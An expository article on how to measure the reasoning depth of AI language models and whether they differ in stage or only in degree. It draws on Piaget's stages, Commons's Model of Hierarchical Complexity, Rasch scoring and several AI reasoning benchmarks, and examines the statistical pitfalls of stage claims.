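# Measuring how deeply AI systems reason, and whether they differ in stage or in degree

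## What reasoning depth and a stage are

An AI system's reasoning depth is the greatest number of dependent steps, or levels of organisation, in a task that it can complete. Most work on it concerns language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to predict what text comes next and can therefore answer questions, write code and solve puzzles. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Computer scientists mostly want to know how far a system gets before it fails. Developmental psychologists have argued for decades over a related question, whether children's thinking improves by degrees or passes through stages, each with its own way of thinking.

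If one language model scores 40% on a benchmark of a hundred questions and another scores 80%, the second is better at the test, but the scores don't show whether it has more of the same ability or reasons in a way the first cannot. It may have answered the same forty questions plus the forty next hardest. It may also have failed a dozen that the first model got right, which would be odd if the two differed only in degree. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that accuracy gives every question equal weight, so a correct answer to an easy question adds as much to the total as a correct answer to a hard one. Models with nearly the same score can also differ in which kinds of questions they answer well. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two models that scored 64.97% and 64.85% on BIG-Bench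 Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The gap was seven correct answers out of 5,761, yet one model did better on questions about the order of adjectives and the other on logical deductions about three objects.

The scores of 40% and 80% could even belong to one model tested under two conditions. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these "reasoning systems" and says they solve more complex problems by breaking a task into smaller steps. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model may do far worse when it must answer immediately than when it can write out intermediate steps and use a calculator, so any measure of depth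 holds only for the conditions of the test.

### Steps, levels and time

Dependent steps are the easiest kind of depth to count. Suppose five people each hold an object, and Ana has a key. Ana swaps with Ben, then Ben swaps with Cleo, then Dan swaps with Eve. Cleo now has the key, and working that out takes two steps, the second of which depends on the first. The swap between Dan and Eve makes the puzzle longer but not deeper. *SanSi* (2026) uses puzzles like this, with five people, irrelevant swaps and a one-in-five chance of guessing right. It counts a model as reaching a given depth if the model answers at least 75% of the puzzles correctly at that depth and at every smaller one. Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model trained on the puzzles, reached depth 3 when it answered in a single pass. The 75% cut-off is a convention, and a lower one could raise this figure but not reduce it.

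Levels of organisation are different from the number of steps. Adding up a column of twenty numbers takes nineteen dependent additions, all of them the same kind of action on the same kind of thing. Deciding whether three sweets among four children is as generous as six among eight takes only two divisions and a comparison, but the comparison works on the results of the divisions rather than on sweets and children. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, quotes a description of proportions by Bärbel Inhelder, a close collaborator of the psychologist Jean Piaget, as "operations applied to operations". Michael Commons later built a formal ranking of tasks on this idea. Tests of AI systems seldom separate levels from steps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) partly does so by varying the length of a chain of algebraic steps separately from the depth of the tree that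 an expression forms. However, putting an operation inside another of the same sort arguably adds steps without adding a level.

Depth can also mean the time that a task takes a skilled person. If a programmer needs four minutes to correct the label on a chart and two hours to trace a fault through several files, tracing the fault is the deeper task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed human experts on a range of tasks and then estimated each AI system's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. For o3, a leading OpenAI model at that time, this was about 110 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The method also measures a model together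 with its harness, the software it runs inside, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that most of the models ran inside METR's own.

Reasoning can easily be deep in one of the three senses but not in another. A clerk who copies six hundred rows by hand may spend as long as a mathematician on a short proof, though no row depends on the one before it. A system could have a long time horizon on work like the clerk's and still fail the question about sweets.

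### Piaget's stages and the criteria for a stage

The best-known theory of cognitive stages comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980), who divided development into four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants learn through their senses and movements and come to understand that an object still exists when they cannot see it. In the preoperational stage, which EBSCO's *Jean Piaget's theory of cognitive development* dates from two to seven, children use symbols and engage in pretend play, but their logic has gaps. In the standard example, given in the textbook *Theories of Development*, an adult lines up two matching rows of five coins and spreads one out while the child watches, and the child then says that the longer row has more. In the concrete operational stage, from about six or seven, children can reason systematically about objects and events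 and no longer make this mistake. The formal operational stage starts at ten to twelve and brings reasoning about hypotheses and general definitions. One of Piaget's problems for this stage has a snail crawling along a board while the board slides across a table. Younger children understand each movement and its reverse, but according to Piaget, they cannot combine the two movements until adolescence.

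A stage in the full sense has to meet five conditions. Everyone must reach the stages in the same order, whatever their speed. Each higher stage must include the lower one as a part. The change between stages must be qualitative, so that behaviour is organised in a new way and the child does not merely do more of the old things. The abilities that belong to a stage must arrive together across tasks, and the transition must be abrupt. Piaget's own five criteria partly overlap with these. Three were fixed order, shared structure and integration of the lower stage, and the other two, consolidation and equilibration, were vaguer. Critics derived the prediction of sudden spurts from equilibration.

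Brainerd showed why fixed order and inclusion are often not strong evidence of stages. Multiplication of whole numbers is repeated addition, so no valid test will find a child who can multiply but not add. Brainerd called this a measurement sequence, in which the later skill consists of the earlier one plus something more. The order comes from the definitions and doesn't show that adding and multiplying are stages of the mind. The same objection applies to AI, because a puzzle with five swaps contains a puzzle with four. Language models that fail at different depths will therefore fall into a neat order whatever goes on inside them. If a model could multiply but not add, Brainerd's argument would give reason to suspect the test first, perhaps because the model had memorised the products.

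Qualitative change is harder to define. Fischer and Bullock (1984), in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, note that learning addition changes a child's behaviour qualitatively but hardly counts as a new level, and they complain that researchers had rarely stated how large a change must be to count. Unity across tasks is also a problem, because children perform unevenly on tasks of the same theoretical level, which Piaget himself recognised and called décalage. Children typically grasp first that rolling a ball of clay into a sausage doesn't change the amount of clay, later that it doesn't change the weight, and later still that it doesn't change the volume. Brainerd added that the structure that supposedly unites a stage can come from the theorist rather than the children. He wrote out the coin problem, which young schoolchildren solve, in the same four-element algebra that Piaget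 attributed only to adolescents.

Brainerd thought that, of all these conditions, only an abrupt transition could persuade a cautious researcher, because a spurt in many skills at once suggests a common cause. In *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, van der Maas and Molenaar (1992) added the stricter requirement that the behaviour must jump while its causes change smoothly. A child's sudden improvement on entering school therefore does not show a stage transition, because the cause was also sudden. The same applies to a language model that improves sharply after its developers adopt a new training method or attach a new tool.

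Fischer and Bullock judged that children "do not develop in stages as traditionally defined", because change is gradual, uneven and different from child to child. They kept a weaker notion, in which children move through orderly sequences of steps within a domain, and these steps often mark a change in how behaviour is organised. A stage in this sense is a level of performance that learners reach in a fixed order and that differs from the level below in organisation, not only in amount. Unity and abruptness are then evidence for a stage rather than part of its definition.

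### Three hypotheses about AI systems

On the simplest hypothesis, all AI systems have some amount of a single reasoning ability, and they differ only in how much. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, puts this into a formula. It places test-takers and questions on one scale and gives the probability P that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

P = 1/(1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty)))

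When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. When ability exceeds difficulty by 1, P is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Psychologists devised the model for human test-takers, and *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) applies it to language models.

Suppose for simplicity that every question on the benchmark has difficulty 0. The models that scored 40% and 80% then have abilities of -0.41 and 1.39. On harder questions, with difficulty 2, the formula predicts that they will score about 8% and 35%. The gap in percentage points changes, but on every question the stronger model's odds of success are six times the weaker model's (4 to 1 against 2 to 3 on the original test). A richer version of the formula, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* uses, also gives each question a discrimination, a number for how sharply success rises with ability. The ratio of the odds then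 varies between questions, but as Luo and colleagues explain, the abler model still has the higher predicted chance on every question.

A difference in degree can look like a sharp limit on what a model can do when steps depend on one another. If a model gets each step right with the same probability, its chance of finishing a chain is multiplied by that probability at every step. Two models that score 40% and 80% on chains of ten steps would be right on about 91% and 98% of individual steps. On chains of fifty steps, they would score about 1% and 33%. *seqBench* (2025) reports roughly this form of decay in every model it covers and summarizes each model by the chain length at which success falls to about 37%. That length ranged from 1.6 steps for the small model Llama-3.2-3B to 85.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which implies that they get about 53% and 99% of steps right.

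Newer models do not always follow that curve. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), which uses questions with two possible answers, GPT-5.5 stayed accurate to depth 16 and declined at depths 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed close to it through depth 12, then fell sharply and ended near the 50% expected from guessing. A constant rate of error per step would have lowered both models' accuracy from the start. But the Rasch formula also gives a long plateau and a late fall if difficulty rises evenly with depth, so the curves are still compatible with a single scale on which GPT-5.5 is slightly higher.

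The scale may, however, have thresholds. Van der Maas and Molenaar's example of a well-defined discontinuity is boiling, where steady heating produces a sudden change. An AI system's underlying ability could likewise grow evenly while its performance on some family of tasks stays low and then jumps. Test data should then show two clusters of systems, one that fails nearly the whole family and one that passes it, with few in between. If the threshold marks a stage, performance on tasks that share an organisation should also jump at about the same level of ability.

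A steep slope is easy to mistake for a threshold. With a discrimination of 5, a system's chance of success on a question rises from under 1% to over 99% as its ability moves from one unit below the question's difficulty to one unit above. The rise is smooth, but only results from systems with abilities inside that gap would show this. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a "hard internal limit" in GPT-4o Mini, an older OpenAI model, which solved every problem of up to four dependent steps and none of five or more. Other models in the same test scored 25% or 50% at isolated step counts, which suggests that there were only a handful of problems at each step count, too few to distinguish a threshold from a steep slope.

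A sharp fall in one model's accuracy as problems get longer doesn't show a difference in stage, which requires a break between models. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), for example, five models' accuracy fell steadily with depth on two kinds of task. On a third, which required chains of inference about social relations, every model collapsed beyond five steps, and even the best fell to 50% success at about 4.7 steps. This is good evidence that the third kind of task is hard, but it gives no reason to place any two of the models at different stages, because they all collapsed beyond the same depth.

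The remaining hypothesis is that systems reason in distinct kinds of ways. If so, no single number per system would fit the data, because whole groups of questions that are easy for one system would be hard for another. Errors would also be systematic. The child who watches the row of coins grow longer applies a rule, that longer means more, and so gets the question wrong nearly every time, whereas guessing would sometimes succeed. A language model's score well below chance on a particular type of question is similar evidence. Distinct kinds of reasoning would be stages only if they came in a fixed order, since two systems could reason differently with neither above the other.

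Reversals between models do occur, but a study by Luo and colleagues suggests that some may depend on which answer is correct rather than on how the models reason. They extended the Rasch model by also giving each language model and each question a position on a map, where closeness raises the chance of a correct answer, and fitted it to 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard. In one task about following directions, the questions formed two clusters, one of 145 questions whose correct answer was "No" and one of 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". Two variants of the same Mistral model differed by only 17 correct answers overall, but one was about 30 percentage points ahead when the right option was A, and the other was about 35 points ahead when it was C. Two other models had totals 14 apart. When the researchers removed the estimated effect of the correct answer from their scores, one rose hundreds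 of places in the ranking and the other fell hundreds. Models still had distinct profiles of successes and failures after the correction, but these may come from what a model saw in training as easily as from how it reasons.

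## Ranking tasks by hierarchical complexity

Stages differ in organisation, so measuring a stage requires a way to rate how much organisation a task demands. One formal attempt is the Model of Hierarchical Complexity, which Michael Commons, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, and Francis Richards developed in the early 1980s. It gives every task a whole number, its order of hierarchical complexity. *Introduction to the Model of Hierarchical Complexity* (Commons, 2007) criticises earlier stage theories for scoring people's responses and ignoring the task. Researchers using the model work out what a task requires before anyone attempts it, then look at who succeeds. The analysis doesn't refer to brains, ages or mental structures, so in principle it applies to a machine as well as to a child.

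### What makes one action higher than another

An action of a higher order must meet three conditions. Its definition must refer to actions of the next lower order, it must organise two or more of those actions, and the way it organises them must not be arbitrary. Commons and Richards (2002), in *Organizing Components into Combinations*, give washing the dishes and taking out the trash as a pair that fails the third condition. Even if people always do these chores in the same sequence, the reverse would work equally well, so together they form a chain that is no higher in order than either chore alone. Repeating one kind of action, as in 2 + 3 + 4 + 1, doesn't raise the order either.

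Commons, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Model of Hierarchical Complexity Produce Significant Gaps between Orders*, put adding and multiplying at the same order, 7. Multiplying meets the first condition for a higher order, because 3 × 5 means 5 + 5 + 5, but it fails the others, because the additions can come in any sequence. The task 3 × (4 + 1) has order 8, because the solver must follow a rule about how adding and multiplying fit together, and neither operation contains that rule. Adding first gives 5 and then 15. Multiplying first gives the same answer only if the solver distributes the 3 over both numbers: 3 × 4 = 12, 3 × 1 = 3, and 12 + 3 = 15. Someone who works out 3 × 4 and then adds 1 gets 13, which is wrong.

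Brainerd's objection to fixed sequences still applies. Multiplying no longer ranks above adding, but every order-8 task includes order-7 actions by definition, so learning the order-7 actions first is not evidence of stages.

The formal version of the model uses a function h, which gives each action a whole number starting from 0. The function is inductive, meaning that it works out the order of a complex action from the orders of its parts. If actions a and b lead to the same outcome in either sequence, they form a chain:

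h(a then b) = max(h(a), h(b))

If a and b have the same order and their sequence affects the outcome, they form a coordination:

h(a then b) = max(h(a), h(b)) + 1

Adding and multiplying both have order 7, and the sequence in which they are done determines whether the result is 15 or 13, so the second formula gives 8. As Commons and colleagues print it, this axiom compares the orders of the two sequences instead of their outcomes. That would be circular, because the axiom should determine those orders, but a definition later in the same paper uses outcomes. Under two further axioms, a more complex action gets a larger number and the relation is transitive. Under an optional fifth, each order adds the same amount of difficulty. Therefore, any two actions are comparable and nothing lies between one order and the next.

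These rules do not settle the order of complexity of a long sequence of dependent steps. Suppose a key passes from the first to the last of nine people in a line through eight swaps between neighbours. The sequence matters, because reversing it would leave the key with the second person instead of the ninth. If all eight swaps count as the parts of a single coordination, the puzzle is one order above a single swap. If they are grouped into pairs, then pairs of pairs, then two halves, each grouping adds an order, and the same puzzle is three orders above a single swap. Commons's wording of the third condition can resolve this, because it also requires that the lower-order actions alone could not accomplish the result. Anyone who can track one swap can track eight in a row, so on this reading the puzzle stays at the order of one swap.

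The order of such a puzzle therefore depends on the scorer's judgement. Learning Discourses' *Model of Hierarchical Complexity* raises a related concern about an apparent disconnect between the model's mathematical foundation and the claim that it has no cultural or species bias. The reliance on the scorer's judgement is a practical problem for AI systems because many tests of reasoning depth consist of this kind of sequence.

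### The orders from 0 to 16

Published lists of the orders differ in length. Commons listed 15 in 2007, numbered 0 to 14, and the 2014 paper has a sixteenth. Another version has 17 because it inserts an "automatic" order for organisms with a single hard-wired response. This raises the number of every order above it by one, so adding moves from order 7 to order 8. The table gives both numberings, with descriptions adapted mainly from Commons. Order numbers in the text follow the 2014 paper.

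| 2014 paper | 17-order version | Name | Typical performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Calculatory | A program manipulates 0s and 1s |
| – | 1 | Automatic | One fixed response to one stimulus |
| 1 | 2 | Sensory and motor | Moving limbs, lips or eyes |
| 2 | 3 | Circular sensory-motor | Reaching for, grabbing and shaking objects |
| 3 | 4 | Sensory-motor | Forming concepts |
| 4 | 5 | Nominal | Using single words as names and commands |
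| 5 | 6 | Sentential | Chaining words, following short sequences |
| 6 | 7 | Preoperational | Telling stories, making simple deductions |
| 7 | 8 | Primary | Adding, multiplying |
| 8 | 9 | Concrete | Long division, planning deals |
| 9 | 10 | Abstract | Forming variables, using "all" and "none" |
| 10 | 11 | Formal | Solving a problem with one unknown |
| 11 | 12 | Systematic | Coordinating several variables |
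| 12 | 13 | Metasystematic | Comparing whole systems |
| 13 | 14 | Paradigmatic | Fitting metasystems into a new paradigm |
| 14 | 15 | Cross-paradigmatic | Crossing paradigms to form a new field |
| 15 | 16 | Meta-cross-paradigmatic | Reflecting on the limits of crossing paradigms |

Commons matches orders 0 to 3 with Piaget's sensorimotor stage, 4 and 5 with the preoperational stage, 6 to 8 with concrete operations and 9 to 11 with formal operations. The names of the orders are a poor guide to these matches, because the order that Commons calls preoperational falls within Piaget's concrete stage. Orders 12 and above have no counterpart in Piaget, and Commons writes that few people perform above formal operations.

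### Long questions and high-order questions

Horizontal complexity is the amount of information in a task. Commons measures it by the number of yes-or-no questions the task involves, each worth one bit. Finding out how one penny landed takes one question, and two pennies take two. Adding twelve numbers instead of three increases horizontal complexity without changing the task's order of hierarchical complexity.

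A task can take many steps without ranking high in hierarchical complexity. If a language model is asked to total forty two-digit numbers, it needs 39 additions, but they are all the same kind of action and can be done in any sequence, so the task stays at order 7. Asking whether the hours on a four-hour clock combine in the same way as quarter turns of a square is a higher-order task. On a clock that returns to 0 after 3, adding 2 to 3 gives 1, and three quarter turns followed by two more leave the square where one quarter turn would. Every hour matches a number of quarter turns and every sum agrees, so the answer is yes. To work this out, the model has to treat the clock and the rotations as two systems and compare them. Commons places the recognition of isomorphism, an exact match in structure between systems, at order 12, the metasystematic order.

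A language model could easily do better on the second question. If it got each addition right 99% of the time, it would total the forty numbers correctly on about 68% of attempts. But the clock and the square are a standard example in algebra textbooks, so a model could answer correctly by recalling the comparison. A task's order describes what the task demands from someone who works it out, and a correct answer does not show that the solver worked it out.

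The same difficulty arises with 3 × (4 + 1), because 5 + 5 + 5 also makes 15 and the repeated additions have only order 7. Commons acknowledges that adding gives the same result, and says that people who can do both "display a greater freedom of mental functioning". In their scoring manual, *Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System (HCSS)*, Commons, Miller and colleagues (2005) credit a participant with the higher order for completing the task by the coordinated method, which a tester cannot determine from the answer 15 alone.

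Some evidence suggests that order matters more than length for people. Commons and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants solved problems about a balance beam, algebra, infinity and laundry, the last adapted from Piaget's pendulum experiment. In all four sets, a problem's order was by far the best predictor of performance, with coefficients between 0.92 and 0.98. Adding the number of calculations explained at most a further 2.5% of the variation. However, this comparison depends on how widely order and the number of calculations varied among the problems. If all the problems had been of order 7 but had needed anything from two to two hundred calculations, the number of calculations would have been the better predictor.

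### One success is enough

Once every task has an order, the model defines a stage in one line. For a performer S and a collection of tasks A,

stage(S, A) = the largest h(a) among the tasks a in A that S completes successfully

Commons defines a performer's stage as the highest order completed "at least once". The 2014 paper leaves out those words but keeps the formula, which a single success still satisfies. A stage applies only to a performer on a particular set of tasks. Commons expects a performer's stage to differ from one area to another and considers this unevenness, called décalage, normal, though it was a problem for Piaget's theory.

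Suppose a program answers every question with a random whole number from 1 to 50, and a tester gives it 100 different problems like 3 × (4 + 1), all with answers in that range. The program has a 2% chance of being right on each. The chance that it fails all 100 is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, so it has an 87% chance of earning order 8. With only 10 problems the chance would be 18%, and with 400 it would exceed 99.9%. Flipping a coin would do even better on yes-or-no questions like the one about the clock and the square. Ten such questions would give it a 99.9% chance of reaching the metasystematic order, which is above the level of most human adults.

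The score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Because a stage is a maximum, further attempts can raise it but never lower it, and one of two identical programs could score a stage higher just by having more tries. Benchmarks for language models often contain thousands of questions, and a harness may let a model attempt each one repeatedly, so the rule would inflate the scores that researchers want to compare. The rule is more reasonable for tasks that are almost impossible to complete by luck. Someone who writes one correct and original proof of several pages can clearly organise such an argument at least some of the time.

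Commons and Richards set a stricter standard, calling performance at a stage consolidated when it reaches 95% and transitional anywhere below that. The random program would have essentially no chance of getting 95 of the 100 problems right. But a system with a 90% success rate would still be in transition to a stage that the "at least once" rule would have awarded it at a much lower success rate, and the 95% threshold is a convention, like the 75% that *SanSi* uses for its swap puzzles. A test against guessing would be less arbitrary. The random program should get about two of the 100 problems right, and it would get seven or more less than 1% of the time, so a score of seven is good evidence of something besides luck, though not of mastery.

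*Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages* treats success on tasks as evidence for a stage, though never completely conclusive evidence. It proposes representing stages as fuzzy sets, in which membership comes in degrees, so a child can be partly in a stage. This handles mixed results well, but it removes the sharp boundaries that make a stage more than a region on a scale.

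### Gaps by definition

Commons regards tasks as "quantal", meaning that a performer either completes a task correctly or does not complete it. He compares the orders to the rings around an atomic nucleus, and states that stage is discontinuous because it has the same gaps as the orders. This discontinuity follows from the definitions, so it would hold even for a performer whose ability grew smoothly.

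A language model that can already add and multiply might improve evenly on order-8 tasks during training, from a 0% success rate to 100%. Its stage would be 7 until its first success and 8 from then on, so a graph of its stage would show a sudden jump, perhaps while the model was still failing 98 of every 100 such tasks. The scoring rule produces this jump, whereas Van der Maas and Molenaar wanted evidence that behaviour itself can jump while its causes change smoothly. For the same reason, two AI systems that receive stages 7 and 8 may be almost identical in ability.

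The model alone therefore cannot show a break in anyone's performance. That would take data on difficulty, which is why Commons and others used the Rasch model to check whether people find tasks of adjacent orders sharply different. The same dimension can also be scored more finely. Dempsey's *The Lectical Scale* describes Dawson's related system, which gives one text a score of 1137, within a phase labelled 11b. Dempsey compares Commons's orders to feet and Dawson's units to millimetres. Gradual development can look like a series of jumps when it is measured only in the larger units.

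### Are the stages "P-hard"?

Some encyclopedia accounts of the model describe its stages as "P-hard", which sounds like a theorem about how much computation they require, but the term has no meaning for a person's stage or for a single question like 3 × (4 + 1). It describes a family of problems whose inputs can grow without limit, such as evaluating a logical circuit of any size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by some fixed power of the length of the input. A problem is P-hard if every problem in P can be converted into it by a simple procedure that uses very little memory.

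The primary texts use the phrase "hard and distinct". Developmental psychologists call stages "hard" when they meet strict criteria such as a fixed order, and Commons uses the word this way when he calls Piaget's substages "hard stages". "P-hard" is probably a garbled version of this. The axioms don't mention running time, memory or input length, so no claim about computational hardness could follow from them. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, a study of how people reason about one another's beliefs, sets out what a real proof would need. It first defines a general model of the capacity, because a result about one task may not carry over to others.

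The claim also looks doubtful for the model's own example. A computer needs very little memory to evaluate expressions of additions and multiplications, however long they are. If that problem were P-hard, every problem in P could also be solved with very little memory, which most computer scientists doubt.

### What the authors said about machines

Commons and colleagues accept that computers can perform actions, but they place a computer running a written program at order 0, below a reflex, because it does exactly what the programmer wrote, with no flexibility. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of a stage. A pocket calculator that handles brackets returns 15 for 3 × (4 + 1), a task of order 8, so by the formula it has reached stage 8. One could defend the order 0 placement by saying that the programmer did the organising and the machine only manipulated 0s and 1s. It is unclear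 whether this applies to a language model, which also runs on a written program but gets its ability to answer questions from training, which no programmer wrote out step by step.

Commons thought that machines could rise above order 0. *Intelligent control with hierarchal stacked neural networks*, a patent by Commons and White granted in 2009, describes a stack of separate neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Each network handles one order. It receives the output of the network below, combines those actions into more complex ones and sends corrections back down. Information must pass through every order in sequence, and the number of networks equals the highest order that the task requires. Commons and White argue that in earlier hierarchies of networks, each level discarded information and left a simpler job for the next. They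 put the human maximum at 14 orders, in rare cases, and say that a machine with more networks might surpass the brain. For tasks such as driving, the system in a later patent, *Intelligent control with hierarchical stacked neural networks* (Commons, 2015), also searches an outside database and passes the result to a higher layer. Neither a patent's claims nor its grant shows that a working system performs at these levels.

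The layers of an ordinary neural network are not orders of hierarchical complexity, because the usual training doesn't assign one kind of action to each layer. A model with 80 layers hasn't been through 80 stages. Layers do matter for depth, because they limit how many steps a network can compute in sequence.

*A complete theory of tests for a theory of mind* (2004, in a 2003 journal volume) makes an even stronger claim. This commentary on the AI pioneer Allen Newell's criteria for a theory of how the mind works says that stacked networks meet many of the criteria and "can learn anything that a person can learn". It attributes their shortcomings largely to current technology, which makes the claim difficult to test because any failure could be blamed on the hardware. Leite and Commons, in *Hyper Smart Developmentally Based Stacked Neural Networks*, similarly predict that androids built on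 these principles will be at least as smart as humans and will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They apply their approach to the balance beam.

### Networks on a balance beam

In the balance beam task, a child sees weights at various distances on either side of a pivot and has to say which side will go down. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results. Young children look only at the weights, and later they consider distance when the weights are equal. Older children notice both but get confused when one side has more weight and the other more distance. They learn to multiply last, if at all. The psychologist Robert Siegler described these stages as four rules, and researchers have tried since the 1980s to reproduce the sequence in neural networks.

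Sofia Leite reviews these attempts in her doctoral thesis, *Foundation of a Hierarchical Stacked Neural Network model for Simulating Cognitive Development*, which Commons co-supervised. James McClelland's 1989 network followed the children's progression but barely reached the multiplication rule. Shultz and colleagues used networks that added new units as they learned. These networks showed stage-like performance only when the training included extra problems about weight. Without those problems, they skipped the first two rules and went straight to the third. Other researchers obtained the last rule by building multiplication into the network. Leite blames Siegler's rules, which describe how children behave on one test and don't measure the difficulty of the problems in advance.

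Her alternative was to sort the beam problems by their order of hierarchical complexity. *Hierarchical growth in neural networks structure*, a journal article, uses this approach. The researchers trained the smallest adequate network separately on each subset of problems, then compared the networks for adjacent orders. They found three different progressions of network structure, with similar accuracy. They also built more complex networks out of simpler ones without replacing them, which avoids catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses an old skill when it learns a new one.

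Leite's thesis distinguishes two kinds of transition between successive networks. Memory-based transitions happen when a problem has more dimensions to keep track of, and operation-based transitions happen when the operation itself becomes more complex. The second kind seems to accompany the move from abstract to formal reasoning. More dimensions look like more information, which the model would normally classify as horizontal complexity, so some of the model's boundaries between orders may be differences in degree that don't require a new organisation.

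The simulations are weak evidence that machines develop in stages. The researchers divided the problems by order and gave each group its own network, so they built the separation between levels into the design. Three network structures also did equally well, which suggests that a problem's order doesn't determine how a network must work inside. Leite calls the results preliminary and presents them as support for the method's plausibility. She also states that ordinary networks learn by continuous adjustment, whereas development is discrete and cumulative. If she is right, a stack of networks has stages because its designers put them there, and there is no reason to expect stages in an ordinary network trained on everything at once.

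### Scoring a language model

These patents and simulations concern purpose-built networks, so they don't provide a score for any current language model. But the definitions of hierarchical complexity imply a way to produce one. The tester would choose a subject and write many tasks at each order, for example sums, then expressions with brackets, then equations with an unknown. Tasks at different orders should need about the same number of calculations, because otherwise a long task might be mistaken for a high-order one. The questions have to be new, and open enough that a guess almost never succeeds. The tester would set the required success rate in advance and report results separately for each subject, with and without tools.

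Final answers alone would not show whether a model had coordinated the simpler actions, because 5 + 5 + 5 and 3 × (4 + 1) both equal 15. The tester would also have to look for signs of coordination in the model's chain of thought, although the written steps may not match the computation behind the answer.

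## Whether stages show up in people's scores

Orders of hierarchical complexity have gaps between them by definition, so only data can show whether people's performance has gaps too. In a few scores, a steep but gradual rise can look like a sudden jump, and psychologists have looked for signs that tell them apart. Van der Maas and Molenaar took several signs from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that jump while their causes change smoothly, and matched them to the kinds of data that developmental psychologists already collected. The physicist Robert Gilmore had derived these signs mathematically.

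### Four signs of a step

One possible sign of stages is a gap in the difficulty of questions. Suppose a Rasch analysis gives four arithmetic questions difficulties of -2.2, -2.1, -1.9 and -1.8 and another four difficulties of 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, with nothing near the middle. If the questions differed only in degree, the eight would spread out, perhaps at -2.2, -1.6, -0.9, -0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.1. These difficulties are in logits, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A gap between questions doesn't imply a gap between children, though. If a child's ability rises smoothly from -1 to 1, their success rate rises from 73% to 95% on questions of difficulty -2 and from 5% to 27% on questions of difficulty 2, without a jump in either.

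Two clusters of scores with few in between suggest that the children themselves are at different stages. The table gives invented results for two groups of twenty children who each answer ten questions. Both groups average five correct answers.

| Correct answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children on a slope | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
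| Children on either side of a step | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Real scores sometimes look like the bottom row. In 1970 Peter Bentler reported the scores of 560 children aged four to eight on a test of conservation, the understanding that Piaget's coin and clay problems call for. The scores formed two clusters. Bentler thought this counted against stages, because he had expected a third cluster of children in transition. Van der Maas and Molenaar disagreed, because they expected a child in transition to switch between the two ways of answering rather than settle in the middle. But two clusters can also appear without stages, either when the questions are so alike that a child who works out one gets them all right, or when ability grows smoothly but very quickly for a while.

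A sudden jump in one person's scores is more direct evidence of stages. Suppose one child takes a ten-question test every week and gets 1, 2, 1, 1, 9, 10 and 9 questions right, while another gets 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Only the first child's scores jumped, but a researcher who tested them only in the first and last weeks would have recorded 1 and 9 for both. Even weekly tests cannot distinguish a jump from a climb that takes three days.

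The remaining sign is hysteresis, where behaviour switches at one point as its cause increases and at another as the cause decreases. Preece (1980), whose model van der Maas and Molenaar discuss, applied this to children who don't yet understand conservation of weight. As an experimenter rolls a ball of clay into a longer and longer sausage, a child first says that it is heavier because it is longer, and later that it is lighter because it is so thin. Suppose the child switches at 20 centimetres but, when the experimenter pushes the clay back together, keeps saying "lighter" until the sausage is only 12 centimetres long. Without hysteresis, the child would switch at the same length in both directions, say 16 centimetres. Both answers are wrong, so this jump falls within a stage and doesn't mark the start of a new one. A child who dislikes changing an answer would also show the same lag.

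Hysteresis is hard to test in development because the researcher has to reverse the cause, and age can't be reversed. Short-term memory is a more plausible cause than age, but it is also hard to raise and lower at will. Van der Maas and Molenaar therefore wanted several signs to occur together. Besides the signs above, they expected children's answers to become unstable near a transition, as the old way of answering competes with the new one. Fast, continuous improvement could produce two clusters, but it should not produce the other signs.

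### A hundred laundry problems

Commons and colleagues looked for gaps between questions. They recruited 113 adults, aged 18 to 70, through online mailing lists and asked them to predict whether stained laundry would come out clean, given the results of some earlier washes. In primary problems, each earlier wash used one ingredient, and the new wash repeated one of them. Concrete problems used four ingredients, but the answer still appeared among the earlier washes. In abstract problems, participants had to work out which of two variables, such as the type of bleach, decided the result. In formal problems, they had to find the deciding variable among four. In systematic problems, the result depended on a combination, such as a certain bleach with a certain water temperature.

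The difficulties of the roughly 100 questions ran from -4.56 to 3.94 logits, and every question of a higher order was harder than every question of a lower one. Order alone explained about 97% of the variation in difficulty. The average gap between the hardest question of one order and the easiest of the next was 0.655 logits, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 between neighbouring questions of the same order. This is strong evidence that the orders predict which of these problems people find harder.

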